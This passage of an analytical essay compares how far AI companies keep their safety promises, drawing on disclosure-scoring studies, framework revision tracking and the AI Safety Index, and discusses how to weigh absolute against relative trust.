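If B's true rate were the same as A's 2 per 1,000, 200 random pages from B would have a 33% chance of containing at least one damaging passage. Even if B's rate were half of A's, the chance would be 18%. If the 200 pages contained no damaging passages, B's true rate could still be as high as about 15 per 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one company's rate was double the other's, a researcher would need nearly 12,000 random pages from each.

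Real disclosures are hardly ever random, which makes the comparison even less reliable. If B's leaker searched 20,000 pages for the worst 200, the one damaging passage may be the only one in all 20,000, which would make B's true rate a fortieth of A's. But if B's own lawyers chose the 200 pages to make the company look good, a damaging passage they missed would suggest that the unreleased pages contain many more.

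A lack of leaks is almost no evidence in a company's favour, because the company doesn't decide whether someone leaks its messages. But failing to publish safety tests or explain policy changes should count a little against a company, because it controls those disclosures and would have a reason to make them if its record were good.

### Scoring what companies disclose

One way to make the comparison fairer is to ignore leaks. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments excluded them, along with press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently answered 30 yes-or-no questions about each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76%) and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

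OpenAI scored 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst at showing how they protect their models' weights from theft. The study gives two averages, 17% in the summary and 23% in the results. They differ only in Palantir's score, which is zero in the first and full marks in the second. The overall average of 53% includes Palantir's full marks, so 23% is probably the intended figure.

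Because the study excludes leaks, it measures disclosure more than conduct. OpenAI got the highest score for a period that included its exit agreements. Wang and colleagues also chose to credit constructive steps even if a company did something that contradicted them. Meta therefore earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

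Some points were also very easy to get. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Four of the 30 questions concerned labelling AI-generated images and audio, and companies that didn't make image or audio models passed these automatically, which could add 13 percentage points to their scores.

The study is still useful for comparing companies because a lawsuit against a company can't lower its score. Its results are weak evidence of whether a company would keep a promise that cost it a lot of money.

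### Comparing promises and how they change

Other researchers have compared what companies promise in their safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

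A high score here means that a company has promised more, and more precisely, not that it has kept its promises. Companies can also change their promises. The scores came out two months before Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, so its 34% applies to a policy that no longer exists.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared how openly companies make such changes. He collected every public version he could find of 12 companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. For each important change, he checked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation would learn what had changed and in which direction.

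Eight of the revisions came with a written explanation but no marked-up text. Those explanations did not describe 64% of the changes in that much detail. Some of these changes were partly announced, as when a company said its safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive but didn't say which ones. The explanations gave no hint of 30% of the changes.

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to announce 70% of these changes clearly, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu doesn't infer that companies were hiding anything, since employees may prefer to write about the new measures they are proud of.

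Anthropic is the only company that has published marked-up versions showing every edit, and it has done so for five of its seven revisions. It didn't publish one for the largest, the February 2026 rewrite. Zhu found 86 important changes in that revision, and Anthropic didn't mention 27 of them in its explanation, even in general terms.

One weakness of the study is that Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed disputed cases himself, but no other person coded the documents independently. The models also disagreed fairly often about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. These disagreements moved the main percentages by a few points but did not reverse the finding that companies announce weaker commitments less clearly.

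### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than promises. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published the latest edition in July. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six categories:

- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, or preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities
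- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The evidence included company documents, tests of the models, news reports and answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the categories they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts used fixed standards instead of grading the companies against one another, but each expert could decide how to weight the indicators.

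Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI got 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got just under 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute included press investigations and accusations by employees, so a company that draws more scrutiny can get a lower grade. Scrutiny doesn't seem to decide the ranking, though. Reviewers gave Meta a D+ for governance despite criticising it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent, while DeepSeek, which had no reported cases of retaliation, got an F.

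Reviewers disagreed about how to judge DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral on so little evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers. The lack of reports deserves little weight, since reporters may never have looked, and none of the three companies has published a policy that would protect an employee who spoke up.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers have strong concerns about advanced AI. These views could make every company's grades harsher. They are less likely to explain why one company did better than another, unless the reviewers favour companies whose leaders share their fears. Such a preference could partly explain Mistral's last place, because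 reviewers lowered its grade for downplaying the risks.

Mistral also told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that a few companies shouldn't decide in secret what is safe for everyone. That is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

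The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and finds it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety. It also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The gap between Anthropic's and xAI's grades is too large to be due to the choice of reviewers, but the gap between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's might be. The institute also gives OpenAI's score as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

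### xAI and Google DeepMind

Leaked executive messages have played a much smaller part in arguments about xAI and Google DeepMind than in arguments about OpenAI or Anthropic. Comparing the four companies on the same kinds of documents gives a different impression.

| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Framework changes not clearly announced | AI Safety Index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
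| Anthropic | 80% | 62% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 57% | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 63% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | No explanations published | 0.65 |

Anthropic's 62% leaves out the five revisions for which it published every edit, so the company was more open overall than that figure suggests.

xAI avoids a bad score in two of the three columns by having nothing to score. It was not one of the companies that signed the White House commitments. It also published no explanation for any of the four revisions that Zhu traced, so he could not calculate what share of the changes its explanations had missed. Those revisions contained 88 important changes, 43 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Someone who looked only at the percentages might think Microsoft, which left 86% of its changes unclear, had the worst record.

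Both companies had signed the commitments made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which included publishing a safety framework. xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025 and said it would finish the policy within three months. Apart from a lightly edited draft ten days later, the next version Zhu found is from August. In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, which it published the following month.

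These failures are small compared with dropping a promise to pause, but the company still didn't do what it had said it would, and no leak is needed to confirm that. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to release decisions. They gave it an F for current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children on a large scale.

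xAI had answered the institute's survey for every earlier edition but did not answer this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect the missing answers. It was free to give them, however, so its silence is a fair reason for a lower grade.

Google DeepMind's record is better but has similar gaps. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a summary of its safety testing about three weeks later. It had explained that the first release was only experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that outside experts had tested the model. Both sides could be partly right, because promising to test a model is different from promising to tell the public about the tests.

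DeepMind has also made one of its thresholds vaguer. Its framework used to refer to AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Zhu found that the newer wording refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, although the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". METR could question Anthropic's claim to be just below a factor of two because Anthropic's policy includes a number, but nobody could challenge a similar claim from DeepMind on that basis.

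The institute's reviewers thought DeepMind had effectively abandoned its earlier commitments to pause. They could not tell which body inside the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They also mentioned complaints of retaliation and employees' objections to military contracts. On policy, they contrasted the public statements of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's conduct, which they called "largely uncooperative".

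None of this shows what executives at xAI or Google DeepMind say to one another in private. A search of their messages as thorough as the ones at OpenAI and Meta would very probably turn up something embarrassing. Readers should judge the two companies mainly on their published records. xAI's record is clearly worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and DeepMind's is slightly worse.

### Untrustworthy compared with whom?

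In November 2025, Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, published a post calling Anthropic untrustworthy. Samin argued that the company's leaders had misled people about staying behind the frontier, quietly weakened their safety policy and lobbied against strong regulation. Samin also urged employees to ask whether Anthropic would keep its promises to them if that meant falling behind competitors.

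Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, agreed that the post contained evidence of "various shady things" and that someone should collect it. But he called "Anthropic is untrustworthy" an "extremely low-resolution claim", because it was unclear whether the comparison was with other AI companies, companies in general or people in general. He thought a good critic should name a standard, measure the company against it, and consider whether leaders had been dishonest or had merely changed their minds.

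Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. He did so because he was also defending a biotechnology company with links to OpenAI, which Samin had criticised earlier. The shares give little reason to discount what he said about Anthropic. An OpenAI shareholder has little to gain by protecting a main competitor's reputation, although criticism of one AI company may hurt the others too.

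Samin replied that a conclusion doesn't always need to be nuanced to be true, and asked for specific examples of unfairness. Ngo gave several, including the claim that Anthropic was now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know what share of each company's staff, computing power and executives' time went into products, and the post didn't include those figures.

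Another participant in the discussion thought Ngo had missed the point. In their view, Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them, which was relevant to whether it would keep its promises when it had a reason not to, regardless of what other companies did. An Anthropic employee said he had private information that supported the opposite conclusion, but readers can't check it.

One of Samin's accusations shows how a critic could satisfy both sides. He wrote that Anthropic had put secret non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and dropped them only after people criticised OpenAI for something similar. A reasonable standard would be that no company should secretly make departing employees promise silence. If Samin is right, both companies fell short. OpenAI's version was worse because it threatened to take away shares that people had already earned, whereas a severance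 agreement normally offers departing employees extra money.

### Absolute and relative trust

Ngo and his critic were partly answering different questions. One is about absolute trust, which is how confident someone is that a company will keep a particular promise. The other is about relative trust, which is whether the company is more likely to keep that promise than its competitors are. Anthropic can deserve more trust than xAI without deserving enough for someone to rely on its word.

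| Decision | Kind of trust needed |
|---|---|
| A government decides whether to inspect AI companies or rely on their promises | Absolute |
| A government has to buy an AI system from one of three companies | Mostly relative |
| An engineer chooses between job offers from two AI companies | Mostly relative |
| The same engineer decides whether to work on advanced AI at all | Absolute |
| A hospital decides whether to upload patients' records to any AI service | Absolute |

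A company needs to be more trustworthy in absolute terms when a broken promise would do more damage. If inspecting a company costs $10 million and would prevent a breach causing $1 billion of harm, the inspection is worth paying for whenever the chance of a breach is above 1%. A government should therefore inspect both a company it trusts at 90% and one it trusts at 60%, and it doesn't need to know which is better.

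The engineer with two job offers has the opposite problem, because learning that Anthropic broke a promise doesn't help much without knowing how OpenAI behaved in a similar situation. Differences in how much each company has been exposed also matter more when choosing between them. An engineer who underestimates how bad both companies are may still choose the right one, but seeing thousands of messages from one and hardly any from the other may lead to the wrong choice.

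People often confuse whether a company is more trustworthy than its competitors with whether it is trustworthy. "Anthropic ranks first for safety" only compares it with other companies, but it can easily sound like a recommendation to trust Anthropic. The institute's reviewers gave it only a C+, and that grade is more useful to a regulator than the ranking. Someone who reads that Anthropic is untrustworthy may make the opposite mistake and switch to a competitor with a worse record.

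One participant in the argument over Samin's post pointed out that in some industries, such as auditing, a firm that loses its reputation for honesty can quickly go bankrupt. No AI company seems very trustworthy by that standard. Governments could reasonably aim for it, but it won't help anyone choose between today's companies.

### Judging a company that promises more

A company that makes a lot of promises will probably break some of them. If critics count only broken promises, the safest strategy for a company is to promise as little as possible.

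The share of promises that a company keeps is a better guide than the number it breaks. A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that it will keep the next one. It adds one to the number of promises kept, adds two to the total number made, and divides the first by the second:

- A company that has kept 16 of 20 promises gets 17/22, or 77%.
- A company that has kept both of its two promises gets 3/4, or 75%.
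- A company that has made no promises gets 1/2, or 50%.

The company with four broken promises therefore deserves slightly more trust than the one with a perfect but very short record. The formula assumes that all the promises are equally hard to keep, which is rarely true. Keeping 16 promises to join forums and publish blog posts would be weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to withhold a profitable model.

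There is still a good argument for judging a company more harshly for breaking a promise than for never making one, because people rely on promises. Someone who joined Anthropic because of its commitment to pause gave up other jobs to do so, whereas nobody joined DeepSeek on that basis. Those employees have reason to feel wronged, and others have reason to rely less on the company's next promise. But the broken promise isn't a reason to think that the company's models are more dangerous than those of a competitor that never promised anything.

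Research on hypocrisy suggests why people often react more strongly than that. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan et al., 2017) found that people take someone's condemnation of bad behaviour as a sign that the person behaves well, and find it more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied directly about their own conduct. They did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted to doing what they condemned, but admitting to something unrelated didn't help.

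If people judge companies in the same way, a company that attacks a competitor's safety record implicitly makes a claim about its own. Dario Amodei's "safety theater" memo would then make any later weakness in Anthropic's safeguards look worse. Anthropic's open admission that it was dropping the pause commitment should have softened the reaction, but only partly, because it had already benefited from the promise for more than two years. However, Jordan and colleagues studied how people react to individuals, not whether those reactions are accurate. A reader's anger at a hypocritical company may be understandable but not a good measure of how likely the company is to break its next promise.

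Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Beware Isolated Demands for Rigor* describes another way to be unfair, which is to apply a strict but reasonable standard only to claims or people you dislike. A critic who condemns Anthropic for weakening its pause commitment should check what its competitors did. According to the institute's reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened theirs too. That doesn't excuse Anthropic for breaking its promise, but it makes the change a poor reason to prefer any of those three.

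The reviewers may themselves have held Anthropic to a stricter standard than its competitors. They noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had all reversed earlier bans on military use, and that xAI was committed to deploying military AI "without ideological constraints". But they explicitly counted military work against only Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements". Anthropic had started such work early, and press reports linked its model to a strike on a school in Iran, so it may have deserved more criticism than some of the others. Those reasons don't clearly justify criticising it more than xAI, which had promised fewer limits.
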